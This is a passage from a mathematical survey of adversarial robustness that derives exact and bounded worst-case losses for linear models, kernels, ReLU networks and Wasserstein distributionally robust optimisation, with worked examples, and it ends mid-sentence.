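The hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), consists of two straight pieces that meet at m = 1. When m is below 1, an attack lowers the margin along the same sloped piece, where the loss equals its tangent, so the additive form 1 − m + ε‖w‖∗ is exact. When m is above 1, the gradient is zero, so the gradient penalty is zero too. This is correct if m is at least 1 + ε‖w‖∗, since no allowed perturbation can push the margin below 1. If m is between 1 and 1 + ε‖w‖∗, an attack can raise the loss, but the penalty is still zero. With m = 1.2 and ε‖w‖∗ = 1, for example, the attacked loss is 0.8 and the penalized loss is 0.

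A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on the norm of its weights, which applies whatever the margins are. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, identified the adversary for which this penalty is exact. The adversary has one budget c for the whole training set, so that the sizes ‖δᵢ‖ of the perturbations add up to at most c. Suppose the data are non-separable, meaning that every linear classifier gets at least one training example wrong. That example is on the sloping piece of the hinge, so an adversary who spends the entire budget on it gains c‖w‖∗. Spreading the budget over several examples can't gain more, because the slope is never steeper than 1. The worst total loss is therefore

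Σ max(1 − mᵢ, 0) + c‖w‖∗

for every w and b. It stays the same if the adversary may change only one example.

In adversarial training each example has its own budget. If n examples all lie on the sloping part of the hinge loss and the adversary can move each of them by c, the adversary can raise the total loss by nc‖w‖∗. An SVM with penalty coefficient c and 50,000 training examples is thus protected against an adversary who moves one example by c, or all of them by c/50,000. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage of the SVM, because they consider it overly conservative to assume that every example suffers its worst disturbance at once.

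If the data are separable, the additive form is only an upper bound. When every margin exceeds 1 + c‖w‖∗, no allowed perturbation raises the loss, but the penalty is still c‖w‖∗. This matters in practice because SVMs often apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs, and some popular transformations, including the one defined by the Gaussian kernel, always make the training examples separable.

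### Squared error

In linear regression the target y is a number, and the loss is the square of the residual r = y − ⟨w, x⟩. The adversary can shift the residual by any amount up to ε‖w‖∗ in either direction and will push it away from zero. The worst case is

(|r| + ε‖w‖∗)² = r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖∗ + ε²‖w‖∗²

The input gradient is −2rw, so the gradient penalty is the middle term. The tangent misses exactly the last term.

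That term matters most when the model fits the data perfectly. With more parameters than examples, many choices of w make every residual zero. The penalized loss is zero for all of them, but the exact objective equals ε²‖w‖∗², so it is lowest for the one with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that this perfect fit minimises the exact objective over all w when the radius is below a threshold that they compute from the data. Above a second threshold, the minimiser is w = 0.

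The best w can change abruptly as ε grows, even with a single training example. Let x have ℓ2 length 1 and let y = 1, with an ℓ2 adversary. The best w is a multiple αx, and the square root of the loss is |1 − α| + ε|α|. The minimum is at α = 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1, and at α = 0 for any ε above 1. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to the squared error, gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly from 1 toward 0 as λ grows.

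Between the two thresholds, adversarial training often behaves like the Lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso. The similarity comes from the middle term. Suppose the targets are positive, the inputs have mean zero, and w is small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then |r| = r for every example, and the average of r is the average target ȳ, whatever w is. The middle term becomes 2εȳ‖w‖₁, a Lasso penalty. The last term also increases with ‖w‖₁, so the minimiser is also a Lasso solution for some λ. Ribeiro and colleagues show that an approximate version holds without these conditions on the targets and predictions if the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

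The theoretical guarantee for the Lasso requires λ to scale with the noise in the targets. In the corresponding guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training, the required radius does not depend on the scale of the noise, which is useful to statisticians because that scale is usually unknown.

Ribeiro and colleagues also cover every convex loss of a linear prediction, including losses that are neither decreasing nor symmetric. The adversary can move the prediction anywhere within ε‖w‖∗ of its clean value. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the endpoints, so the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses at the two endpoints.

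### Perturbing the whole data matrix

Adversarial training limits the change to each example. The limit could instead apply to the change in each feature across all the examples. The n training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, so each column holds one feature, and r now denotes the vector of all n residuals. If the adversary adds a matrix Δ to X, the residuals become r − Δw.

*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) lets the adversary change column j by any vector of ℓ2 length at most cⱼ, and uses the unsquared loss ‖r‖₂. By the triangle inequality, the attacked loss is at most ‖r‖₂ + Σcⱼ|wⱼ|. The adversary can reach this bound by changing every column along r, with signs chosen so that the contributions add up. With equal limits c, the penalty is c‖w‖₁, and the minimisers are those of the Lasso for a suitably adjusted λ. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*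 (2026) gives this theorem as the link between the Lasso and robustness.

The adversary in this theorem differs from the ℓ∞ adversary of adversarial training, who can change each entry of X by up to ε. The ℓ∞ adversary adds ε‖w‖₁ to every |rᵢ| and can't focus the attack on examples whose residuals are already large. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, show that the length of the residual vector after the attack then lies between ‖r‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ and ‖r‖₂ + √n·ε‖w‖₁. With 100 examples, ‖r‖₂ = 10 and ε‖w‖₁ = 1, these bounds are 11 and 20. If every residual is 1, each becomes 2 and the length after the attack is 20. If one residual is 10 and the others are zero, the length is √(11² + 99), or about 14.8, so no single coefficient on ‖w‖₁ gives the correct penalty in both cases.

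Their general results show that, for a loss ‖r‖ₚ and an adversary limited in the ℓq norm of all the entries of Δ together, the additive form is exact for every w and every vector of residuals if and only if p is 1, q or ∞. With a separate limit for each example, as in adversarial training, it is exact only for p = 1 and p = ∞. In the worst case, the sum of absolute errors then rises by nε‖w‖∗ and the largest error by ε‖w‖∗, whatever the residuals are. For every other p, the additive form exceeds the worst case for almost all residuals, if w isn't zero.

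Even when the penalised objective differs in value from the worst-case objective, the two can have the same minimiser, as happens with the Lasso under the conditions above. But Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that in some problems the robust solution does not minimise the penalised objective for any penalty strength.

Sums of perturbations work as they did for the gradient penalty. The elastic net for regression, ‖r‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ + μ‖w‖₂, is the exact worst case when the adversary adds two matrices to X, one with columns of length at most λ and the other with total ℓ2 size at most μ. (Bertsimas and Copenhaver write the first limit as one on each entry of the matrix, which their own bounds for that case rule out.)

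### More than two classes

A linear classifier with several classes has a weight vector wₖ for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. Let aₖ be the score of class k minus the score of the correct class y, so aₖ is negative if the classifier ranks y above k. A perturbation δ changes aₖ by ⟨wₖ − w_y, δ⟩, which is at most ε‖wₖ − w_y‖∗.

If the loss depends only on the largest lead, the worst case is still exact. The adversary maximises over δ and the loss over k, and two maximisations can be done in either order:

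max over δ, k of { aₖ + ⟨wₖ − w_y, δ⟩ } = max over k of { aₖ + ε‖wₖ − w_y‖∗ }, with k ≠ y

So it is easy to decide exactly whether any allowed perturbation changes a linear classifier's answer, however many classes there are.

Cross-entropy depends on all the leads at once. It equals ln(1 + Σexp(aₖ)), summed over the rival classes. Raising every lead to its own worst value gives the closed form

ln(1 + Σ exp(aₖ + ε‖wₖ − w_y‖∗))

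but a single δ can't usually achieve all of these values together, so this is only an upper bound. Consider a one-dimensional input x = 0 with ε = 1. The correct class has weight 0, its two rivals have weights 1 and −1, and all the scores are zero. The clean loss is ln 3 = 1.099. The adversary can help one rival only by hurting the other, and the best it can do is ln(1 + e + 1/e) = 1.408. The closed form helps both and gives ln(1 + 2e) = 1.862. The gradient penalty is zero, because the two rivals' contributions to the input gradient cancel, so the penalized loss stays at 1.099.

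### Kernels and ReLU networks

Kernel methods are linear in a transformed input Φ(x), which can have infinitely many coordinates. If the adversary perturbs Φ(x) directly, the results for linear models still apply. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train kernel regression on the exact worst case, (|r| + ρ‖f‖)², where r is the residual, f is the fitted function and ρ is the perturbation radius in the transformed space.

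A real adversary changes x, though, and can reach only those points of the transformed space that are images of actual inputs. The formula is then an upper bound on the damage from input perturbations that move Φ(x) by at most ρ. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), the squared distance between two transformed inputs is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), so the bound covers perturbations with ‖δ‖₂² up to (1/γ)·ln(2/(2 − ρ²)). With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, that is a radius of 0.37. (The table of radii in the paper has ρ in place of ρ², which would give 0.54. A perturbation of that length moves Φ(x) by 0.71, well outside the ball.)

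A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Inputs for which the same units have nonzero output form a linear region, and inside it every score is a linear function of x plus a constant. For two classes, if the whole perturbation ball lies in one region, the worst case is φ(m − ε‖∇m‖∗), where ∇m is the gradient of the margin m with respect to the input. This is the formula for a linear classifier, with ∇m in place of yw.

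Whether the ball fits can be checked unit by unit. Let a be the input to a given unit and v the gradient of a with respect to x. Within the region, a perturbation can move a by at most ε‖v‖∗, so the unit can't switch if

|a| ≥ ε‖v‖∗

The ball lies in one region exactly when this holds for every hidden unit, a condition that is hard to satisfy in a network with a million hidden units.

The gradient penalty can miss the worst case even in a network with one hidden unit. Let the margin be m(x) = 2 − 10·max(x, 0), and take x = −0.1 and ε = 0.2. The unit is off, so the gradient is zero and the formula predicts no increase in the loss. But the adversary can move x to 0.1, which switches the unit on, lowers the margin to 1, and raises the logistic loss from 0.127 to 0.313. The formula can also overestimate the worst case. If m(x) = 2 + 10·max(−x, 0), the margin at x = −0.1 is 3 and the gradient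 predicts a drop to 1, but the margin can't fall below 2. The formula can still be exact when the ball crosses into another linear region, if the worst perturbation stays in the first.

Even within a single region, putting the penalty outside the loss causes the same error as it does with logistic loss in the linear case. For multiclass cross-entropy, the closed form is again only an upper bound.

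### Losses that are convex in the input

Cross-entropy with a linear classifier is convex in x, and for such losses duality does give the exact worst case. Write F(u) for the loss at input u, and suppose F is convex and closed. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, F(u) is the supremum over z of ⟨z, u⟩ − F*(z). Substitute u = x + δ and maximise over δ first. The only term containing δ is ⟨z, δ⟩, whose maximum is ε‖z‖∗, so

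max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of F(x + δ) = sup over z of { ⟨z, x⟩ + ε‖z‖∗ − F*(z) }

This is a case of Toland–Singer duality. In *A Fenchel-Rockafellar type duality theorem for maximization*, Singer (1979) proved that the supremum of f − h equals the supremum of h* − f* for any function h, provided f is convex and closed. Taking h to be the indicator of a bounded set gives a formula for the largest value of f on that set. In *On Subdifferential Calculus and Duality in Non-Convex Optimization*, Toland (1979) summarized a similar theory he had developed for a problem in mechanics. *Solving polyhedral d.c. optimization problems via concave minimization* (2019) states the result for minimising a difference of two convex functions, where the primal and dual optimal values are equal if the subtracted function is closed. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the same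 duality in a proof about worst cases over distributions of data.

For F(t) = t²/2 at x = 1 with ε = 0.5, the conjugate is z²/2, and the right-hand side is the supremum of z + 0.5|z| − z²/2 over z. The maximum occurs at z = 1.5 and equals 1.125, which is F(1.5). At z = 1, the gradient of F at x, the expression equals 1.0, which is the value of the tangent approximation.

This match holds in general. Setting z to the input gradient g makes the Fenchel–Young inequality an equality, so F*(g) = ⟨g, x⟩ − F(x) and the expression in braces becomes F(x) + ε‖g‖∗. The gradient penalty therefore corresponds to one choice of z. The best choice is a gradient at the worst perturbed input, which the adversary doesn't know in advance.

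This suggests repeatedly computing the gradient at the current perturbed input and moving to the worst perturbation for that gradient. When F is convex, no step can lower the loss. In the example, the first step goes from 1 to 1.5, and further steps stay there. However, the iteration can stop at a poor local maximum. The reformulation is exact, but it moves the hard search from δ to z, because the term ε‖z‖∗ is convex and maximising a convex term is what made the original problem hard. At x = 0 in the same example, the expression is 0.5|z| − z²/2, which has two separate peaks, at z = 0.5 and z = −0.5. With an ℓ∞ ball in d dimensions, there can be a peak for each of the 2ᵈ sign patterns.

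The ℓ1 ball is an exception. A convex function on a polytope is largest at one of the corners, and the ℓ1 ball has only 2d corners, compared with 2ᵈ for the ℓ∞ ball. Each ℓ1 corner puts the whole budget on one coordinate. For a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring the pixel range, evaluating a convex loss at all 6,144 corners gives the exact worst case.

For a linear classifier, the dual formula also explains the error in the cross-entropy bound. Let p be any list of probabilities over the classes, with entropy H(p) = −Σpₖ ln pₖ, and set a_y = 0. The exact worst case is

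max over p of { Σ pₖaₖ + ε‖Σ pₖ(wₖ − w_y)‖∗ + H(p) }

The closed-form bound replaces the norm of the average, ‖Σpₖ(wₖ − w_y)‖∗, with the average of the norms, Σpₖ‖wₖ − w_y‖∗. By the triangle inequality, the second is at least as large as the first. The gap is large when the vectors wₖ − w_y for different rival classes point in opposite directions, as in the example with weights 1 and −1.

### Losses that are concave in the input

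If the loss is a concave function C of the input, the maximisation is easy and so is its dual. For any z, C(x + δ) is at most ⟨z, δ⟩ plus the largest value of C(u) − ⟨z, u − x⟩ over all u. Maximising over δ and then choosing the best z gives

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of C(x + δ) = min over z of { ε‖z‖∗ + max over u of [ C(u) − ⟨z, u − x⟩ ] }

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2015), in *Deriving Robust Counterparts of Nonlinear Uncertain Inequalities*, turned this into a general method for robust constraints that are concave in the uncertain quantity. The method combines the support function of the allowed set with a conjugate of the constraint function, and the two can be derived separately. Every z gives a valid upper bound on the worst case, so a search that doesn't find the best z still produces a guarantee.

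Setting z = g again gives the tangent value, C(x) + ε‖g‖∗. For C(t) = −t²/2 at x = 1 with ε = 0.5, this value is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, while the exact worst case is −0.125, reached at z = −0.5. The gradient penalty overestimates the worst case for concave losses and underestimates it for convex ones. A deep network's loss is usually neither convex nor concave, so the penalty alone does not bound the worst case from above or below.

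### Quadratic losses and the trust-region problem

The problem of maximising a quadratic loss over an ℓ2 ball has an exact dual that is easy to solve, even when the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Let the loss be ℓ(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩ + ½δᵀHδ, where the symmetric matrix H holds the second derivatives. Maximising this subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε is called the trust-region problem, after optimisation algorithms that rely on a quadratic model only within a ball, the trust region.

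Choose a number μ ≥ 0 and add ½μ(ε² − ‖δ‖₂²) to the loss. This term is never negative inside the ball, so it can only raise the maximum. If μ is larger than every eigenvalue of H, the new function is concave in δ and has its peak at δ = (μI − H)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. Evaluating it there gives the upper bound

ℓ(x) + ½με² + ½gᵀ(μI − H)⁻¹g

Minimising over μ, a convex problem in one variable, gives the best bound. If the minimum lies strictly inside the range of μ, the derivative there is zero, so ε² = gᵀ(μI − H)⁻²g. The right-hand side is the squared length of the peak δ, so δ lies on the surface of the ball and the added term is zero. The bound therefore equals the loss at an allowed perturbation, and the duality gap is zero.

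The minimum can also lie at an end of the range. If it is at μ = 0, the added term is zero and the peak is inside the ball. If μ approaches the largest eigenvalue of H, the peak may not reach the surface of the ball, but the adversary can add a multiple of the corresponding eigenvector until δ does. The function being maximised is flat in that direction, so its value doesn't change and the bound is again exact.

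When the curvature is zero, the formula reduces to ½με² + ‖g‖₂²/(2μ). Its minimum, at μ = ‖g‖₂/ε, is ε‖g‖₂, which is the gradient penalty. For t²/2 at x = 1 with ε = 0.5, the best μ is 3, and the total is 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 1.125, as before.

With two pixels, the curvature can change the direction of the attack as well as its value. Suppose g = (1, 0), ε = 0.5, and the curvature is 10 along the second pixel and zero along the first. The gradient penalty is 0.5, and its worst perturbation changes only the first pixel. The true increase is 1.30, at δ = (0.1, 0.49), which mostly changes the second pixel, where the gradient is zero.

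The argument depends on having a single quadratic constraint. An ℓ∞ ball has one constraint for each pixel, δᵢ² ≤ ε², so it needs one multiplier per pixel. The dual still gives an upper bound, but that bound can exceed the true maximum. Suppose there are three pixels, the radius is 1, the gradient is zero, and the loss changes by −(δ₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₃ + δ₂δ₃). The loss would increase most if every pair of pixels moved in opposite directions, but three pixels can't do that. The true maximum is 1 and the best dual bound is 1.5. With more pixels, problems of this kind include max-cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is NP-hard. So no formula that is quick to evaluate can be exact for all quadratic losses on ℓ∞ balls unless P = NP.

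### Exact, hard and bounded cases

In the table, "tractable" means the value can be computed from a formula or by solving a convex problem, assuming that any conjugate involved is easy to compute.

| Model and loss | Allowed perturbations | Worst case or bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes, loss φ decreasing in the margin | Any norm ball | φ(m − ε‖w‖∗) | Exact and tractable |
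| Linear, squared error | Any norm ball | (\|r\| + ε‖w‖∗)² | Exact and tractable |
| Linear, total hinge loss, non-separable data | One budget c for all examples | Σ max(1 − mᵢ, 0) + c‖w‖∗ | Exact and tractable |
| Linear regression, loss ‖r‖₂ | Length at most cⱼ for each feature | ‖r‖₂ + Σcⱼ\|wⱼ\| | Exact and tractable |
| Linear, several classes, largest lead | Any norm ball | Largest aₖ + ε‖wₖ − w_y‖∗ | Exact and tractable |
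| ReLU network, two classes | Norm ball inside one linear region | φ(m − ε‖∇m‖∗) | Exact and tractable |
| Loss concave in the input | Any norm ball | Minimum over z | Exact and tractable |
| Quadratic loss | ℓ2 ball | Minimum over one number μ | Exact and tractable |
| Loss convex in the input | ℓ1 ball | Largest of 2d corner values | Exact and tractable |
| Loss convex in the input | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball | Toland–Singer supremum over z | Exact but hard in general |
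| Linear, several classes, cross-entropy | Any norm ball | ln(1 + Σexp(aₖ + ε‖wₖ − w_y‖∗)) | Upper bound only |
| Linear regression, loss ‖r‖₂ | Each entry of X by at most ε | ‖r‖₂ + √n·ε‖w‖₁ | Upper bound only |
| Kernel regression, squared error | Inputs that move Φ(x) by at most ρ | (\|r\| + ρ‖f‖)² | Upper bound only |
| Quadratic loss | ℓ∞ ball | Dual with one multiplier per pixel | Upper bound only |

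## What are the exact penalties over a whole data distribution?

The adversary could have one budget for the whole data distribution, rather than a separate budget ε for each example, and allocate it wherever it raises the average loss most, as in Xu and colleagues' account of the support vector machine. Duality then gives an exact formula for the worst-case average loss, even if the loss is neither convex nor concave.

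This is a problem in distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the decision that does best under the worst distribution in some set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by these two values includes implausible distributions. A common alternative is the set of all distributions within some distance of the training data. With the Wasserstein distance, the problem is closely related to adversarial training.

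### Moving probability mass

Think of the data distribution P as probability mass on the inputs, for example 1/n on each of n training examples. A transport plan turns P into another distribution Q by moving mass. It can also split the mass at one point and send the parts to different places. If mass moves from x to x′, the Wasserstein distance of order k is the cost of the cheapest plan, where

cost = (average of ‖x′ − x‖ᵏ over all the mass)^(1/k)

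For order ∞, the cost is the largest distance that any mass moves. Changing a label has infinite cost here, so the adversary changes only inputs.

If half the mass moves by 0.2 and the rest stays put, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 at order k = 1, 0.141 at k = 2 and 0.2 at k = ∞. The distance never falls as k grows, so a higher order allows fewer distributions within the same budget ε, and the worst average loss is the same or lower.

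At Wasserstein order ∞, no mass can move further than ε, so the worst transport plan moves each example to the highest-loss point in its ε-ball. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* that this gives the ordinary adversarial training objective.

### A price on distance

For finite k and a continuous loss, the dual replaces the search over distributions with a single number γ, the price of distance:

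max over Q within ε of P of E_Q[ℓ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γεᵏ + E_P[ℓ_γ(x)] }

where ℓ_γ(x) = max over x′ of { ℓ(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖ᵏ }

Here E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q. Every γ gives an upper bound. A plan within the budget has an average ‖x′ − x‖ᵏ of at most εᵏ, so its average loss is at most γεᵏ plus the average of ℓ(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖ᵏ, and that last expression is at most ℓ_γ(x) for every destination x′. The best γ makes the bound exact because the average loss and the average ‖x′ − x‖ᵏ are both linear in the amounts of mass the plan moves, whatever the shape of ℓ.

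The function ℓ_γ is a generalised conjugate of h(δ) = γ‖δ‖ᵏ in which the loss replaces the linear term ⟨z, δ⟩.

To see the effect of γ, suppose the loss is 0 for x below −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 afterwards. Put all the data at x = −3, and take order 1 and ε = 0.1. Moving a point to x′ = 1 raises its loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of 4γ, and no other destination is better than both that move and staying put. So ℓ_γ = max(1 − 4γ, 0), and 0.1γ + ℓ_γ is smallest at γ = 1/4, where it equals 0.025. The adversary achieves this by moving 2.5% of the mass a distance of 4. Adversarial training and the gradient penalty both add nothing here, because the loss is zero everywhere within 0.1 of −3.

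The dual formula is exact here only because the adversary can split the mass at −3. If all of that mass had to move together, the adversary would gain nothing from a budget of 0.1, but the formula would still give 0.025, leaving a duality gap.

### Averages of gradient norms

The gradient penalty reappears when the tangent replaces the loss inside ℓ_γ. At order 2, the inner maximum becomes ℓ(x) plus the conjugate of γ‖δ‖², which is ‖g‖∗²/(4γ). What remains is to minimise γε² + E_P[‖g‖∗²]/(4γ) over γ, and the minimum is

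ε · √(E_P[‖g‖∗²])

For a general order k, the penalty is ε · (E_P[‖g‖∗^q])^(1/q), where 1/k + 1/q = 1. This is ε times a power mean of the gradient norms. At order ∞, q is 1 and the power mean is the ordinary average. As k falls, q grows and examples with larger gradient norms get more weight.

Suppose the budget is 0.1 and two equally likely data points have gradient norms 0 and 2. At order ∞, the adversary moves the second point by 0.1, and the leading term is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. At order 2, the adversary leaves the first point in place and uses the whole shared budget to move the second by 0.141, so the leading term is 0.1 × √2 = 0.141. As the order k approaches 1, the leading term approaches 0.2.

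The leading term can jump at order 1. If the steepest slope of the loss anywhere is 3, the term can be as large as 0.3, because slopes far from the data also matter. Moving a little mass a fixed distance gains an amount proportional to εᵏ. When ε is small, this gain is negligible next to ε for k above 1, but at order 1 it is comparable to the gain from local moves.

Liu and colleagues bound the error of the power mean for ℓ∞ distances, so that ‖g‖∗ is ‖g‖₁. For orders of 2 and above, they assume that moving from x to any x′ changes the gradient by at most H(x)·‖x′ − x‖∞. The error is then at most ε² times the largest H(x) at order 2, and ε² times a power mean of H(x) at higher orders. For orders k between 1 and 2, under a similar condition, the error is at most εᵏ times the largest H(x). With ε = 0.1 and k = 1.1, εᵏ is 0.079, which is so close to ε that the bound does not ensure the leading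 term is a good approximation.

These bounds work poorly for ReLU networks. The gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so H(x) grows without limit as x approaches such a boundary. The order-2 bound is finite for a finite training set, but the example nearest a boundary can determine it. The bound is infinite if the data have positive density around a boundary where the gradient jumps.

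### Order 1 and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of the loss is the smallest number for which |ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs. If an adversary moves the probability mass by ε on average, the average loss rises by at most Lε. This bound is exact if the loss is convex, L is finite and inputs can be any vectors. A convex function never gets less steep as one moves uphill along a line, so the adversary can bring the increase in loss per unit of distance arbitrarily close to L by moving a small fraction of the mass far enough.

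For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, L is ‖w‖∗, so the exact worst case is the average loss plus ε‖w‖∗. This is ordinary logistic regression with a norm penalty on the weights. In the earlier logistic example, with a margin of 2 and ε‖w‖∗ = 1, the worst loss in a ball was 0.313, while the order-1 worst case is 1.127. The added 1 doesn't shrink as the margin grows.

The hinge loss works the same way, and the result also holds for separable data. Xu and colleagues had to assume non-separable data because each example in their setting moves as a whole. An adversary who can split an example can always move a small part across the decision boundary, however large the margin.

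Pixels have a limited range, so the argument about distant inputs doesn't apply to images. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give weaker conditions, which require neither convexity nor an unbounded domain:

- For every training input xᵢ and every x′, |ℓ(x′) − ℓ(xᵢ)| ≤ L‖x′ − xᵢ‖. The inequality doesn't have to hold between two inputs that are both outside the training set.
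- For every xᵢ, there is an x′ at a distance of at least ε where the loss has risen by L times the distance, or by as close to that as one likes.

The worst case is then exactly the average loss plus Lε. The proof builds the worst distribution by moving a fraction ε/‖x′ − xᵢ‖ of each example's mass to its x′, so the average distance moved is ε.

The example with data at −3 is a special case of one of theirs. The steepest slope of that loss is 1/2, but no line from the data point to another point on the graph is steeper than 1/4. The weaker condition therefore gives the correct penalty, 0.025, whereas the usual Lipschitz constant gives 0.05. Equality holds up to ε = 4, where all the mass has reached a loss of 1 and a larger budget cannot increase the loss further.

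If the data are at x = 0 instead, where the loss is 1/2, then L is 1/2 and equality lasts only until ε = 1. (Liu and colleagues state a condition for exactness on bounded domains that would cover this case at any budget. At ε = 2 it predicts a rise of 1, but a loss that starts at 1/2 and never exceeds 1 can't rise by that much, so their condition also needs a limit on ε.)

Chu and colleagues show that if each training input satisfies the two conditions with its own constant Lᵢ, the increase lies between ε times the average Lᵢ and ε times the largest.

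They also give exact penalties at higher orders for losses of the form ψᵏ. For linear regression with squared error at order 2, the worst case is

(√(average of rᵢ²) + ε‖w‖∗)²

where rᵢ is the residual of example i. The adversary moves each input by a distance proportional to |rᵢ|. With two residuals of 1 and 3 and ε‖w‖∗ = 1, the result is 10.47, compared with 10 when each example has its own budget. For ℓ∞ distances, minimising this is the same as minimising √(average of rᵢ²) + ε‖w‖₁, known as the square-root Lasso. The additive ℓ1 penalty on this unsquared loss, inexact in ordinary adversarial training, is therefore exact when the examples share an order-2 budget.

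Chu and colleagues prefer a penalty to the dual formula because the dual formula still contains a maximisation for every example. But the penalty is easy to compute only if L is, and L is easy to compute for linear models but not for deep networks. They leave computing their constant efficiently to future research. Liu and colleagues control a network's Lipschitz constant through the product of the norms of its layers' weights, which is easy to compute but only an upper bound. For example, a network that computes max(x, 0) − max(x, 0) always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product is 2.

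### Fixing the price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi fix γ in advance and train on the average of ℓ_γ(x), which avoids both the Lipschitz constant and the minimisation over γ. With the order-2 distance, this average equals the maximum, over all distributions Q, of the average loss under Q minus γ times the squared distance from P to Q.

A large enough penalty coefficient γ makes the inner problem easy to solve. Suppose distances are Euclidean and the gradient of the loss changes by at most M‖x′ − x‖₂ between any two inputs. The loss can then curve upwards at a rate of at most M, while the term −γ‖x′ − x‖₂² curves downwards at a rate of 2γ. If γ is larger than M/2, their sum is strongly concave, so it has one peak, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size gets close to it quickly. Because the worst x′ is unique, Danskin's theorem also justifies updating the weights with the gradient of the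 loss at that x′.

However, a large penalty γ keeps the adversary close to the data. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals 2γ(x′ − x), so the input has moved by ‖∇ℓ(x′)‖₂/(2γ), which is less than ‖∇ℓ(x′)‖₂/M. If M is 100 and the gradient norm never exceeds 5, no input moves by more than 0.05, a tenth of the usual ℓ2 radius for images. A smaller γ allows larger shifts, but the inner problem may again have many local maxima. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps, so there is no finite M, and the method's guarantee requires a smooth activation function.

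### The exact penalty for a fixed ball

Ordinary adversarial training, with a separate ball for each example, also has an exact penalty if there are two classes and the loss is the absolute error. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray found this penalty for classifiers that can be any function of the input, not just those a given network can represent. Bungert and Schmitt start from that result.

Let the label y be 0 or 1, let the classifier's output u(x) lie between 0 and 1, and let the loss be |u(x) − y|. If u takes only the values 0 and 1, this is the zero-one loss, which counts errors. For an example with label 0, the loss is u(x), and the adversary can raise it to the maximum of u over the ball. For an example with label 1, the loss is 1 − u(x), and the adversary wants the minimum of u. So the worst-case loss averaged over the data is

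E[|u(x) − y|] + ε · TV_ε(u)

where TV_ε(u) is the average over the data of

- (max of u over the ball − u(x))/ε, if y = 0
- (u(x) − min of u over the ball)/ε, if y = 1

This holds for every continuous u and every radius, without using a tangent. If u has jumps, the maximum and minimum must ignore sets of inputs of measure zero. The result is possible because, with absolute error, the loss for each label is a straight-line function of u(x) with a known slope.

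For any loss, the amount the attack adds is an exact penalty by definition. TV_ε is more useful because it is also convex in u and doubles when u doubles. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray's problem is therefore convex in u, though not in the weights of a network. The problem also has a solution that is a hard classifier, because the average loss and TV_ε of a soft classifier u are both averages, over thresholds t between 0 and 1, of their values for the hard classifier that answers 1 when u(x) > t. So if u is optimal, almost every threshold gives an optimal hard classifier.

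For a hard classifier, ε · TV_ε is the fraction of examples that it classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the label is 1 with probability (1 + x)/2, and the classifier answers 1 when x > 0. It is wrong 25% of the time. With ε = 0.1, an attack can change its answer on the 10% of inputs within 0.1 of the boundary. It is right on 52.5% of those, so the penalty is 0.0525 and the error rate under attack is 30.25%. The gradient of u is zero everywhere except at the boundary, so a gradient penalty would not capture any of this 0.0525.

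The name "nonlocal total variation" comes from the limit as ε goes to zero. For a smooth u, both (max of u over the ball − u(x))/ε and (u(x) − min of u over the ball)/ε approach the dual norm ‖∇u(x)‖∗. TV_ε(u) therefore approaches the average of ‖∇u(x)‖∗ over the data. The input gradient of |u(x) − y| is ∇u(x) up to sign, so ε times this limit is the gradient penalty.

The ordinary total variation of a function is the integral of the length of its gradient, and the definition extends to functions with jumps. Bungert and Schmitt cite a proof that TV_ε converges to a total variation weighted by the data density, if the density of each class is continuous. The proof uses Gamma-convergence, a type of convergence designed so that minimisers converge to a minimiser of the limit. For a hard classifier, the limit is the size of the decision boundary weighted by the data density. In the example, the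 boundary is the point x = 0, where the density is 1/2, so the limiting formula gives a penalty of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, close to the exact 0.0525.

### Distributions on each ball

Computing TV_ε still means finding the highest or lowest value of u in every ball. In 2026, Bungert and Schmitt derived a dual formula that replaces these values with averages. The maximum of a continuous u over a ball is also the largest average of u under any probability distribution on the ball, because a distribution can put all its mass on a highest point. The dual variables are therefore probability distributions, one on the ball around each x, with separate families for the two labels. Bungert and Schmitt call such a family a random walk, since it describes a random step of length at most ε from each input. TV_ε(u) is then the largest value, over pairs of random walks, of

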